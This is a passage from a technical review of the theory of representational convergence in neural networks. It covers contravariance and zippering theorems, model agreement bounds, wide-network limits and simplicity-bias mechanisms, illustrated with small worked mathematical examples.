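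Real networks never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. If the affine mismatch at both layers shrinks to zero over a series of network pairs from some bounded family, every unit that the task requires eventually has a counterpart, to any accuracy short of perfect. How quickly this happens depends on a constant they have not calculated for any real architecture.

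### How a match can travel back from the last layer

Their other main theorem assumes much less about the middle of the network. It starts from a match at the final layer only and works backwards. They call this "zippering", after a pattern that Thobani and colleagues reported in 2025 in image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers' representations nearly matched under a linear map just before each nonlinear step, matched less well just after it, and nearly matched again at the next layer.

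The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the final layers of A and B have an affine match. Write each final layer as a constant plus a weighted sum of the nonlinear outputs of the layer before. After the affine map, the two sums are equal for every input.
2. Each unit in the earlier layer leaves a signature in its sum. For ReLU, the signature is the set of inputs at which that unit makes the function bend. For softplus, which has no sharp bends, it is a pattern that appears when one extends the function to complex numbers.
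3. If no two units within a network share a signature, none can hide behind another. Every signature in A's sum must then also appear in B's, so each unit in A has a counterpart in B.
4. A unit-by-unit match is also an affine match, so the same argument applies one layer further back, and so on towards the input.

Null networks could undermine this argument. A null network is a stack of layers that transforms its input and then exactly undoes the transformation. Inserting one near the start of A and another near the end of B would leave the two networks computing the same function with different middle layers. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the conditions of the theorem rule out most such cases. The rest require an exact coincidence among the weights, which has zero probability if the weights are chosen at random.

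The two networks need not have the same depth or width. If A has more layers than B, the proof still works as long as the steps being compared can be paired up. Another version allows one unit to correspond to something spread over several neighbouring layers. If B has units that do nothing or duplicate others, these are removed before the comparison.

The result is far stronger than Nayebi's earlier theorem about agents' memories, which allowed any invertible map between them. Here the map can only reorder units and, for ReLU, rescale them. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarity between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. How far this applies to actual networks depends on the theorem's conditions.

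### What the theorem requires

**Both networks must be minimal.** No unit may be idle, duplicate another or cancel out against others, and each must leave its own signature. Modern networks have far more weights than seem necessary, which suggests that they are far from minimal. Yamins and Nayebi reply that *m* should be compared with the width of a layer, not the total number of weights. A standard vision transformer represents each patch of an image with 768 numbers and has 3,072 units in each hidden layer, which isn't excessive given how much it has to recognise. They add that larger language models keep reaching lower losses, so the extra units must be doing something useful.

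This is reasonable, but *m* is the smallest number of units with which *any* network could reach a given loss, so a narrower network that does as well may exist even if training fails to find it. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring the gap between *m* and *d* by narrowing layers, removing units and retraining at smaller widths. Nobody has yet done this for large models, so any value of *m*/*d* for them is a guess.

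**The final layers must already match.** This requires more than good performance on the same task. Two classifiers can both label every picture correctly but give different scores to the wrong answers, and those scores are part of the final layer. An objective that specifies the whole output, such as the probability of every possible next word, comes closer to forcing a match than one that checks only the top answer. The exact theorem shows that minimal networks with matching final layers have matching internals. It includes no measure of task difficulty, so the claim that hard tasks make final layers match needs separate support.

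**The match must be very close if it is to survive many layers.** In the approximate version, a mismatch of size *e* at the final layer can grow by some factor *L* at each step back. In its simplest form, the guaranteed share of matching units is

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod L^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d}$$

where the product runs over the steps and *θ* is how closely two units must agree to count as a match, with 1 meaning perfectly. Take made-up values of *e* = 0.01, *θ* = 0.9, *d* = 100 and *L* = 2 at every step. Three layers back, at least 99% of units must match, and five layers back, at least 90%. Seven layers back, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Large language models have dozens of layers. Yamins and Nayebi have not worked out the real values of *L*, and until they do, the theorem gives no figure for any network in use.

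The theorem requires generic weights. It fails for an exceptional set of weights that a random draw would never hit, but training does not draw weights at random, as Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge. They see no reason why training should favour the exceptional set and leave the question to future work. Under the simplicity-bias hypothesis, training strongly prefers a special kind of solution, which is a reason to investigate the question.

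The proof for ReLU networks needs one more assumption. A unit deep in the network can make the function bend in several separate regions of input space, and the proof assumes that all the bends from one unit in A correspond to a single unit in B. Yamins and Nayebi argue that this also holds generically, but they acknowledge that the ReLU proof assumes some of what the softplus proof can derive.

### What happens in transformers, and in CKA

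Most current language models are transformers, which don't fit the simple pattern of alternating steps. Each transformer block has an attention branch, which moves information between words, and an MLP branch, which is a small ordinary network applied at each word. Both branches add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, which is passed to the next block.

Yamins and Nayebi find that unit-by-unit matching extends to the hidden units of the MLP and, in a modified form, to the parts of the attention branch. It does not extend to the residual stream, where only the affine match propagates backwards, because no nonlinear step acts on the stream one coordinate at a time to single out individual coordinates. They use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who tested the residual stream, failed to find matching units in vision transformers. Yamins and Nayebi expect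 the matches to be in the branches.

A unit-by-unit match also doesn't guarantee a high CKA score. Suppose two ReLU networks each have a layer with the same two units, uncorrelated and equally variable, except that the first unit's activations are three times as large in one network. The units match perfectly by the theorem's standard, yet linear CKA between the two layers is only about 0.78. Including nine copies of the first unit instead of enlarging it would give the same score. Yamins and Nayebi propose correcting for such differences before comparing kernels. They also prove that a nearly perfect CKA score implies a good affine match. A low score is therefore weak evidence against their theory, and a moderate one is hard to interpret.

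They also review existing experiments and find broad support. For example, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that harder tasks made recurrent networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike.

### The same tasks or different ones

All of these theorems concern two networks that solve the *same* task. Huh and colleagues make a broader claim, the Platonic hypothesis, that a model trained on pictures and one trained on text come to share a representation. Yamins and Nayebi regard contravariance as a reason to expect very high similarity between solutions to one task. They describe the Platonic hypothesis as concerning a lower but still surprising level of similarity between solutions to different tasks set in one underlying world. They say its support is mostly empirical, and hope that similar mathematics will eventually cover it.

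The difference is important because adding tasks can make each network more predictable but the two networks less alike, as the linear example shows. If network A has four tasks and network B has four others, whose directions are all at right angles to A's, then at width 4 each network has exactly one workable space of directions. The overlap between the two spaces is 0, compared with an average of 0.40 for two networks with no tasks.

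Suppose instead that all the tasks, A's and B's, depend on the same five of the ten input directions. Each network's four directions must then lie within those five, so the two networks must share at least three. The similarity now comes from what the tasks have in common, and it appears even if no task is on both lists.

Huh and colleagues need something like this second case, and they rely on the idea that all data reflect one reality to supply it. They accept that this can fail, since a system that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little to share, and either might do better with a shortcut suited to its own task. They limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. But many tasks are enough only if they depend on a common set of facts that is small compared with what the networks could represent. Neither the contravariance principle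 nor the theorems establish that real-world tasks do.

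## The case that larger models reach the same optimum

According to the capacity hypothesis, small models differ because each learns a different suboptimal solution. A simple curve-fitting problem shows how this can happen.

### Two families of functions and one target

Suppose a model has to approximate $x^2$ for values of $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, and training picks the function with the smallest average squared error. A straight-line model can compute only functions of the form $a+bx$. Its best choice is the constant 1/3, because a slope that reduces the error on one side of zero increases it by more on the other. A V-shaped model can compute only functions of the form $a+b|x|$, and its best choice is $|x|-1/6$. The two answers differ by 1/2 at $x = 0$ and at both ends. If both families also include $x^2$, both models return exactly $x^2$, even though the other functions they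 can compute still differ.

Extra functions help only if they bring the model closer to the target. Adding $x^3$ to the straight-line family would have left its answer at 1/3. Small models can also agree on a poor answer, as two straight-line models do when both return 1/3. The argument applies best to models with different limitations, and Huh and colleagues intend it to cover different architectures.

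The example meets four conditions that the general argument also needs:

- There is a single best function. Squared error guarantees this if the family contains the average of any two of its members, because the average of two different functions that tied for best would beat both. Classification accuracy gives no such guarantee, since many different sets of scores put the right label on top.
- The models share an objective, or their objectives have nearly the same minimizers. With noisy data, squared error favours the mean and absolute error favours the median. If the noise is lopsided, these differ however large the models are.
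- There is enough data. At *x* = −1, 0 and 1, the functions $x^2$ and $|x|$ have the same values, so those three points can't tell them apart.
- Training finds the optimum. Least squares has an exact solution, but a neural network improves in small steps and may stop somewhere else.

### How much two good models can disagree

Real networks rarely contain a perfect model of their data. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, show that agreement doesn't require one. They define the disagreement *D* between two models *f* and *g* as the average of $(f(x)-g(x))^2$. Writing MSE for the mean squared error, they start from an identity:

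$$D=2\left[\text{MSE}(f)+\text{MSE}(g)-2\,\text{MSE}\!\left(\tfrac{f+g}{2}\right)\right]$$

The more two models disagree, the more their average improves on them. If *f* and *g* are ReLU networks with *n* hidden units each, a network with 2*n* units can compute their average by running both side by side. So the average can't beat the best network of twice the size. Let $R_n$ be the lowest error that any network with *n* hidden units can reach, and suppose *f* and *g* both come within $\varepsilon$ of it. Then

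$$D\le 4\,(R_n-R_{2n}+\varepsilon)$$

For example, suppose doubling the network would lower the best error from 0.100 to 0.098, and training comes within 0.001 of the best error. Then *D* is at most 0.012, so the typical difference between the two models' outputs is at most about 0.11.

This replaces the assumption that a perfect solution is reachable with a weaker one, that doubling the network would hardly help. The two models must then agree even if both are inaccurate. But agreement need not improve quickly with size. Experiments on scaling usually find that the error above its floor falls in proportion to $n^{-\gamma}$, and the bound (leaving aside $\varepsilon$) shrinks at the same rate. Eaton and colleagues say $\gamma$ is typically between 0.05 and 0.5 in large networks. Halving the bound takes four times as many units when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and about a million times as many when it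 is 0.05.

The value of $\varepsilon$ may also be large, because it measures the distance from the best network of that size under *any* arrangement of units, and ordinary training of one fixed architecture may not get close. Even when the bound is tight, it applies only to the outputs.

### The hidden layers remain free

Suppose two networks both compute $x^2$ exactly, using hidden units that square whatever they receive. Network A has one hidden unit, with activation $x^2$. Network B has two, with activations $(x+1)^2$ and $(x-1)^2$, and its output layer combines them:

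$$\tfrac12(x+1)^2+\tfrac12(x-1)^2-1=x^2$$

Network A represents the inputs −1 and 1 identically. Network B represents them as (0, 4) and (4, 0), which are further from each other than either is from (1, 1), its representation of 0. Linear CKA over these three inputs is only about 0.08. More data wouldn't help, because the networks already produce the same output for every possible input.

Huh and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Balestriero and Baraniuk that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activations. A and B show that this can't be true of all networks, so the result must depend on restrictions that rule out such pairs. The minimality condition in Yamins and Nayebi's theorems is one such restriction. It excludes B, which uses two units where one would do. Larger models have more room for this kind of redundancy.

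The gap between reaching the same optimum and sharing a representation is smaller for some objectives. In contrastive learning, a network learns to place related inputs close together and unrelated ones far apart, so the loss depends directly on the final vectors. If all large models reached the same optimum of such a loss, they would share a representation at the final layer, though their earlier layers could still differ.

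### Averaging over many units

The theory of very wide networks offers a different route from size to agreement, and this one does reach the hidden layers. Divide each entry of a layer's kernel by the number of units, *n*:

$$F(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i(x)\,h_i(x')$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit *i* on input *x*. The entry is an average over units, and in an untrained layer the units' weights are independent random draws. The entry therefore becomes more predictable as *n* grows, even though no unit in one network matches any particular unit in another.

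For example, if two inputs are at an angle of 60 degrees and each unit outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of a random weighted sum, a unit gives both inputs the same sign with probability 2/3. The kernel entry is therefore 1/3 on average. It typically varies between seeds by 0.09 with 100 units and by 0.009 with 10,000.

How a wide network trains depends on how its initial weights and learning rate scale with its width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a broad class of such scalings for ordinary layered networks. They proved that if training neither diverges nor leaves the output unchanged, the network approaches either the kernel limit (often called "lazy") or the feature-learning limit as its width goes to infinity. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends this result to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

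| | Lazy limit | Feature-learning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change in one unit's activation during training | about $1/\sqrt n$ | does not shrink with *n* |
| Change in the layer's kernel | shrinks to zero | does not shrink to zero |
| Kernels of networks with different seeds | agree on the untrained geometry | agree on a learned geometry |
| Outputs of networks with different seeds | can still differ | agree |

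In the lazy limit, a network can learn a task while its hidden layers hardly change. Each of the *n* hidden units changes by about $1/\sqrt n$, and its outgoing weight is also about $1/\sqrt n$. Each unit therefore changes the output by about $1/n$, and together the *n* units change it substantially. The change in the kernel is an average over units instead of a sum, so it vanishes as *n* grows.

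The output then follows a simple rule. After a training step on input $x_t$ with correct answer $y_t$,

$$f_{t+1}(x)=f_t(x)-\eta\,K(x,x_t)\,\mathcal L'(f_t(x_t),y_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal L'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. *K* is the neural tangent kernel, which is different from the kernel of a representation. It measures how much a training step on one input moves the output for another, and in this limit it stays fixed throughout training.

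Lazy networks therefore share the geometry of their hidden layers without learning it. Yang and Hu computed the limits for Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In the lazy limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random. In feature-learning networks, cities and states separated more clearly as the width grew. A linear classifier on a lazy network's last hidden layer would do no better than one on an untrained network's, because the classifier's performance depends only on the kernel. So laziness can't explain why models that solve more tasks have more similar representations.

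Lazy networks may not even produce the same outputs. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows that their predictions still vary from seed to seed at infinite width, following a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). This is the reverse of networks A and B, which had the same outputs and different hidden layers. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, disputes the usual conclusion that hidden activations do not vary in the lazy limit.

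*Convergence Without Understanding* also reports similarity that learning did not produce, because it appears among untrained language models. The paper argues that training then makes the models less similar as each develops its own specialised circuits.

**In the feature-learning limit**, the units change substantially, but wide networks change in nearly the same way whatever their seed. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated how much variation remains at finite width. If *q* is a kernel entry or a prediction at some point in training, then across seeds

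$$\text{Var}(q)\approx\frac{C}{n}$$

where *C* depends on the data, the architecture and the training but not on the width. The typical difference between two seeds is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and a hundred times as many units make it ten times smaller. In their two-layer models, stronger feature learning also reduced the final variance, so learning can make networks *more* alike than the lazy theory would suggest.

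This is the strongest theoretical support for the capacity hypothesis, because it predicts that larger networks will share learned representations. It has three main limitations:

- The formula is a leading-order approximation, which Bordelon and Pehlevan derived with the methods of physics and not as a rigorous proof. In a simple two-layer model with *P* training examples, the variance of the training error grew like *P*/*n*, and the approximation broke down once *P* was comparable to *n*. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) adds that at that point the kernels themselves are best treated as random. Large language models train on far more examples than they have units in a layer.
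- Depth can work against width. When feature learning is strong, variation in the kernels can build up from layer to layer, although it becomes smaller relative to the kernels themselves.
- The limit depends on the architecture, the data and the training method. It explains why two seeds of one network agree, but not why a vision transformer should agree with a ResNet, let alone with a language model.

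*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) found the predicted agreement at practical widths on an easy image task, but larger deviations on harder tasks and later in training. Width alone doesn't determine the outcome, since equally wide networks can approach either limit. This fits Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the training procedure and objective determine which similarity criteria independent runs reliably meet.

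### More ways to fit the same data

A larger function class is more likely to contain the best solution, but it also contains more solutions that fit the data equally well. Suppose the training data are only the values of $x^2$ at −1, 0 and 1. A model that can compute $a+bx+cx^2$ has exactly one perfect fit, which is $x^2$ itself. If the family also includes $|x|$, then

$$c\,x^2+(1-c)\,|x|$$

fits perfectly for every value of *c*. Two of the smaller models must agree after perfect training, while two of the larger ones need not. In this case, extra capacity creates the disagreement.

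A fourth data point at *x* = 1/2 would determine *c*, so more data can restore agreement on the function, but it can't remove the freedom in the hidden layers. That freedom also grows with model size, much as extra width restored freedom in the linear example of task constraints.

Huh and colleagues reply that simplicity bias steers training towards the simplest of these fits. In the three-point example, if training picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, then *c* = 1/2, and every model with this family returns the same function, $(x^2+|x|)/2$, rather than $x^2$.

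The reply works only if the models share a preference that selects a single solution. If training instead favoured the fit with the fewest terms, $x^2$ and $|x|$ would tie. Even a shared rule can lead different families to different answers. Under the sum-of-squares rule, a model that could also use $x^4$ would return the average of $x^2$, $|x|$ and $x^4$.

For hidden layers, at least, the capacity hypothesis therefore depends on something that selects among equally good solutions. In the wide-network theory, which never mentions simplicity, training selects the solution, because networks that start with nearly the same kernel follow nearly the same path to one of the many possible fits. The fit they reach depends on which wide-network limit applies. Yang and Hu describe earlier work on a toy model in which lazy training implicitly penalised the squares of the coefficients, while feature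 learning penalised their absolute values. Both penalties favour simple solutions, but they can favour different ones.

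## The case that a preference for simple solutions picks the same one

The preference behind the simplicity-bias hypothesis could arise in several ways, and "simple" means something different in each.

### Random weights usually give simple functions

One source of bias exists before training begins, because vastly more settings of the weights produce some functions than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, showed this with a network that has seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them.

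The team drew random weights up to ten billion times and recorded which function came out. If every function were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead some functions kept coming up, and all the frequent ones were simple. The probability of the *r*-th most common function closely followed

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r}$$

so the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%.

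Here a function is simple if it has a short description. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For this network, the string is the list of its 128 outputs. No method can compute *K* for every string, so researchers use an estimate $\tilde K$ based on how well a standard compression method shrinks the string.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give a general reason for the pattern. It applies to any fixed rule that turns random inputs into outputs. In a neural network, the random inputs are the weights and the output is the function the network computes.

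1. If the rule itself is short to describe, a short program can run it on every input and list each output with its probability.
2. Given that list, a standard code can name each output *x* using about $1-\log_2 P(x)$ bits. An output with probability 1/1,000 needs about 11.
3. The program and the code word together describe *x*, so *K*(*x*) can't exceed their combined length. Likely outputs must therefore have short descriptions.

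Replacing *K* with its estimate gives the working form of the bound:

$$P(x)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the rule but not on *x*. This form is approximate, and Dingle and colleagues checked it on systems such as RNA folding and a model of the body clock. The bound requires likely outputs to be simple, but it still allows some simple outputs to be unlikely.

Valle Pérez and colleagues extend the argument from random weights to trained ones by assuming that training samples almost uniformly from all the weight settings that fit the training data. Functions that fit the data then keep the relative probabilities they had under random weights, so simple ones remain more likely. In the small network, two training methods found functions with roughly the probabilities this assumption predicts, though with some scatter. The team considers the evidence promising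 but the question still open.

### Gradient descent favours low rank

Another mechanism comes from the path that training takes. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied it in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step, so that *N* layers of weights multiply together into a single matrix:

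$$W=W_N W_{N-1}\cdots W_1$$

If the layers are wide enough, extra depth doesn't change which matrices the network can produce, so any effect of depth on the result must come from training.

The network had to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 matrix. Many matrices fit the known entries, and here simple means low rank. A matrix stretches its input along certain directions by amounts called singular values, and its rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Arora and colleagues found that when the weights of a network with N layers start near zero, a singular value σ grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma^{2-2/N}$. A large singular value therefore grows faster than a small one when the gradient from the data is equally strong for both, and the difference is greater in deeper networks.

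| Layers | Exponent | Growth of a singular value of 0.1 relative to one of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | equal |
| 2 | 1 | 10 times as fast |
| 3 | 4/3 | 22 times as fast |
| 4 | 3/2 | 32 times as fast |
| no limit | approaches 2 | approaches 100 times as fast |

Training can fit the data with a few large singular values before the rest have grown. When the true matrix had rank 5 or 10 and the networks were trained on only a few of its entries, those with three or four layers recovered it much better than those with two.

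Earlier researchers had conjectured that training minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues found that when few entries of the matrix were known, training instead reached a solution with a lower rank and a larger nuclear norm than the conjecture predicted. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes a case in which training drives every norm towards infinity while lowering the rank.

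A two-by-two matrix shows how minimizing norm and minimizing rank can conflict. Suppose the top-left entry is missing, the bottom-right entry is 0 and the other two are 1. Filling the gap with 0 gives the smallest norm, with two singular values of 1. Filling it with 100 gives singular values of about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix has a much larger norm but is very close to rank one. Two networks could therefore both be biased toward simple solutions and still reach different ones, if one favored a small norm and the other low rank.

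### Penalties and noise that act on the hidden layers

Short descriptions and low rank, as defined so far, are properties of the whole function. They don't determine how a network computes it. Explicit regularization goes further, because it applies to the weights themselves. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the weights and λ sets the strength. "Simple" now means having small weights. Suppose a network has to multiply its input by 4 in two steps. Multiplying by 1 and then 4 costs 1 + 16 = 17 units of penalty, while multiplying by 2 twice costs 8. Weight decay therefore removes the freedom to stretch a hidden layer and undo the stretch later. If two linear networks of the same depth compute the same function of the same inputs with the smallest possible weights, their hidden layers match up to rotation.

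Ziyin and Chuang (2025) show in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that this match can disappear when the networks receive the same information in different forms. For example, suppose two-layer linear networks A and B must both output a pair of numbers $(x_1,x_2)$. A receives $(x_1,x_2)$ as input, and B receives $(9x_1,x_2)$. With the smallest weights, A's hidden layer holds $(x_1,x_2)$. B must shrink the first number by a factor of 9, and each of its layers shrinks it by a factor of 3, so its hidden layer holds $(3x_1,x_2)$. If the two numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable, linear CKA between the hidden layers is about 0.78, even though both networks have the same output and the same preference for small weights.

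Ziyin and Chuang prove that a different pressure does make such networks agree. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, each step relies on a small random batch of examples, so the steps are noisy. A common approximation treats the noise as an extra penalty on the average squared size of the gradient, which is the vector of slopes that sets each step:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell\rVert^2$$

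where ℓ is the loss on one example. A layer's gradient depends both on the size of the representation coming in and on the size of the error signal coming back. Stretching the hidden layer by a factor *c* multiplies one part of the penalty by $c^2$ and divides another part by $c^2$, so exactly one stretch gives the lowest total.

Solving for that balance in every direction gives the same kernel, up to overall scale, at every trained layer of every such network. This holds even when the networks differ in depth and width, have different frozen linear layers before and after the trained ones, and receive different invertible transformations of the same inputs. Almost all other solutions with the lowest loss lack this property.

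The proof applies only to linear networks whose remaining errors after training are random noise unrelated to the input. Adding weight decay breaks the agreement between the two networks, and so does giving them differently transformed labels. Training without noise also breaks it, because the result then depends on the initial weights.

Ziyin and Chuang say that their mechanism is none of the three proposed causes. They count all the solutions as equally simple because they all compute the same function. That is correct if simplicity is a property of functions, but Huh and colleagues proposed simplicity bias as a limit on representations, and they included implicit regularization, of which the noise penalty is an example. The disagreement is mostly about what "simplicity" means. The theorem supports the idea that a shared bias in training can select one representation, but this bias favours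 small gradients rather than short descriptions.

### A bias without agreement

Even with a strong preference for simple solutions, independently trained networks can learn different functions most of the time. Suppose one function that fits the data has a description of 10 bits, and another 1,024 have descriptions of 20 bits. Each function has a weight of 2 to the minus its length, and a network learns it with probability proportional to that weight. The simple function has weight $2^{-10}$, and the others have a combined weight of $1{,}024\times2^{-20}$, which is also $2^{-10}$. The simple function is over a thousand times as likely as any one of the others, but its probability is only one half. Two independent runs therefore learn the same function only about 25% of the time, and when they do, it is almost always the simple one.

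In general, if function *i* has probability $p_i$, two independent runs agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

The probability that two runs learn the same function can't be higher than the probability of the most likely function. For two runs to agree 90% of the time, one function must have at least 90% of the probability.

The formula also applies to Valle Pérez and colleagues' random networks. Their fitted probabilities imply that two untrained networks compute the same function about 0.02% of the time. If functions were chosen uniformly, the chance would be one in $2^{128}$, so the bias is very strong, but two networks still nearly always compute different functions.

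Agreement depends on how quickly the weights fall, compared with how quickly the number of functions rises, as length increases. If the weights in the example fell twice as steeply, as 2 to the minus twice the length, the simple function would have 99.9% of the probability and two runs would agree 99.8% of the time. Dingle and colleagues make the same point about their bound, noting that each simple output may be far more likely than each complex one while the complex outputs are more likely in total because there are so many of them.

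More training data can raise or lower agreement. If they rule out half of the 20-bit functions, agreement rises from 25% to about 44%. If they instead rule out the 10-bit function and leave all the others, agreement falls to about 0.1%. A simplicity bias therefore increases agreement most when the true function is simple.

These figures count only exact matches. Two of the 20-bit functions might give the same output for nearly every input, so networks that learned them could be alike in practice. That depends on how similar the functions are to one another, which description length alone doesn't determine.

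### Whether there is a single simplest form

Even if the bias were so strong that every network reached a simplest possible representation, the networks would all agree only if there were just one. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies whether there is just one for transducers, which are formal models of systems with hidden states. At each step a transducer receives an input, produces an output and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. A transducer that reproduces an environment's behaviour can serve as a model of it, and Cifuentes treats such models as a stand-in for what a network's hidden layers might contain.

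One transducer reduces to another if merging some of its states produces the other without changing the probabilities at any step. A transducer is minimal if none of its states can be merged in this way. One might expect every model of the same behaviour to reduce to the same minimal form.

Cifuentes gives a counterexample. A system produces a start signal, then outputs either 0 for ever or 1 for ever, each with probability one half. At every step an operator presses one of two buttons, and neither has any effect on these probabilities. Two transducers reproduce this behaviour:

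- **One coin.** The transducer tosses a coin while it gives the start signal, then moves to a state that always outputs 0 or one that always outputs 1. It has three states.
- **Two coins.** The transducer tosses two coins while it gives the start signal. The next button press determines which coin it reads, and it repeats that result for ever. It has seven states, and merging the duplicates leaves five.

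No observer could tell the one-coin and two-coin transducers apart. But the two-coin transducer can't be reduced to the one-coin transducer, because it has a state in which the left button would produce 0 and the right button 1, and the one-coin transducer has no such state. A process that removed redundancy step by step could therefore stop at three states or at five, depending on where it began. Cifuentes proves that allowing errors in the merging doesn't restore a common minimal form, unless the permitted error is so large that any transducer would pass.

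Two restricted types do have a unique minimal form. One is the **linear transducer**, whose state is a vector. Each pair of input and output acts on the state as a matrix, and the probabilities are weighted sums of the state's coordinates. The smallest number of dimensions the state can have is the rank of the Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future. Each entry is the probability of that past followed by that future, given the inputs.

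The coin system needs three. The troublesome two-coin state is not a problem here because it and its mirror image always occur in equal proportion, and their mixture behaves like an ordinary unread coin.

Minimal linear transducers with the same behaviour are identical up to an invertible linear map. Linear stitching would detect this match, but CKA might not.

In a **predictive transducer**, the state contains no information about the future beyond what the history of inputs and outputs provides. Its minimal form has one state for each group of histories that lead to the same predictions, like the minimal memories in Nayebi's theorem about agents. For the coin system, the minimal form has four states: one before the start signal, one after the signal but before the result is known, and one for each result. The one-coin transducer is not predictive, because its state determines the result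 before any output reveals it.

Real networks never learn exactly the same behaviour, so Cifuentes also asks whether these results hold when behaviours differ slightly. They do for linear transducers whose minimal form has finitely many dimensions. If another system's behaviour is close enough to the original's, a linear map carries its minimal form onto the original's, with an error at most proportional to the difference in behaviour.

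Whether predictive transducers that behave almost identically have similar minimal forms depends on how one measures the difference between them. Two systems can behave almost identically overall but make opposite predictions after some very rare history, and their minimal forms then differ substantially. Under a stricter measure that gives full weight to every possible history, the minimal forms remain similar if the difference is less than half the smallest gap between any two states' predictions. In one of Cifuentes's examples, which has three states and a smallest gap of 1/6, the difference must be below 1/12. Language models that agree on ordinary text but differ on rare text might not meet this condition.

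These theorems describe a solution that a simplicity bias could lead training to converge on, but they don't show that training reaches it. Cifuentes notes that earlier experiments found predictive states inside transformers but that nobody has yet found linear transducers there. Because networks represent everything as vectors, Cifuentes suggests looking for them. The linear result on small errors covers only minimal forms, which have all redundancy removed, and Cifuentes found no uniform bound for larger transducers. The contravariance theorems similarly depend on minimality.

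### Whether larger models have a stronger bias

Huh and colleagues also hypothesize that the simplicity bias grows with model size, which could offset the larger number of solutions available to larger models. They cite earlier work on simplicity bias in general but offer no experiment showing that it increases with size.

The mechanisms give different answers. For random weights, Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can express every function, adding parameters should not change the bias much. Dingle and colleagues' estimate of the slope in their bound shows why:

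$$a\approx\frac{\log_2 N_O}{\max \tilde K}$$

$N_O$ is the number of possible outputs, and the denominator is the complexity of the most complex one. The formula doesn't include the number of weights. But the estimate applies only to networks that can already compute every possible function of their input, and no network in use can do that for photographs.

In linear networks trained by gradient descent, the bias towards low rank strengthens with depth, but each added layer strengthens it less. Width doesn't appear in the growth rate. In Ziyin and Chuang's theorem, size has no effect once the layers are wide enough to hold the solution. The claim that bigger models have a stronger bias is therefore true for added depth in these linear networks, but it lacks general theoretical support.

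### Simple for which network

Even a strong simplicity bias leads networks to the same solution only if the same measure of simplicity applies to all of them. Description length depends on the language used. The standard defence is the invariance theorem, which states that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes *K* by at most a constant, however complex the object. That constant hardly matters for very complex objects, but it can change which of several solutions with similar description lengths is simplest. In the earlier example, a change of language that added 10 bits to the simple function's description would remove its advantage.

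Architecture has a similar effect. Suppose two matrices fit the same data, one with a single nonzero singular value of 3 and the other with two nonzero singular values of 2. In a one-layer linear network, the weight decay penalty is the sum of the squared singular values, which is 9 for the first matrix and 8 for the second. In a two-layer linear network, the lowest possible penalty is twice the sum of the singular values, which is 6 for the first and 8 for the second. Weight decay therefore favors the second matrix in the one-layer network and the first in the two-layer network.

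Dingle and colleagues also built a rule with a strong bias unrelated to simplicity. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a fixed table of random +1s and −1s and records only whether each result is negative. Some outputs were far more common than others, but they were no simpler, because the particular table determined which outputs were common. The table takes a long description, which violates the bound's main condition. Two such rules with different tables would generally produce different outputs most often, even though both are strongly biased.

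Common architectures have much shorter descriptions than a random table, which is a reason to expect their preferences to overlap. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' small network, the likely functions were simple by several measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula and how often changing one input changes the answer. These measures were correlated but not identical. Changing the distribution of the random weights had little effect on how unequal the functions' probabilities were.

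The objection is harder to answer when the models take different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues suggest that the representation shared by vision and language models may be simple because the fundamental laws of nature are. But a law that physicists can write briefly need not be simple for a network that receives pixels or words. For example, a very simple function of a photograph's pixels can show whether it is mostly red, which may be impossible to work out from its caption. A single word of the caption may show that the photograph was taken in France, while the pixels may show this only through very subtle features.

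## The case against: equal performance with different internals

The three hypotheses are meant to explain why networks that perform equally well should also have similar internal representations. Sceptics argue that good performance constrains a network's internals very little, and that much of the observed similarity has more mundane causes.

### One function, many kernels

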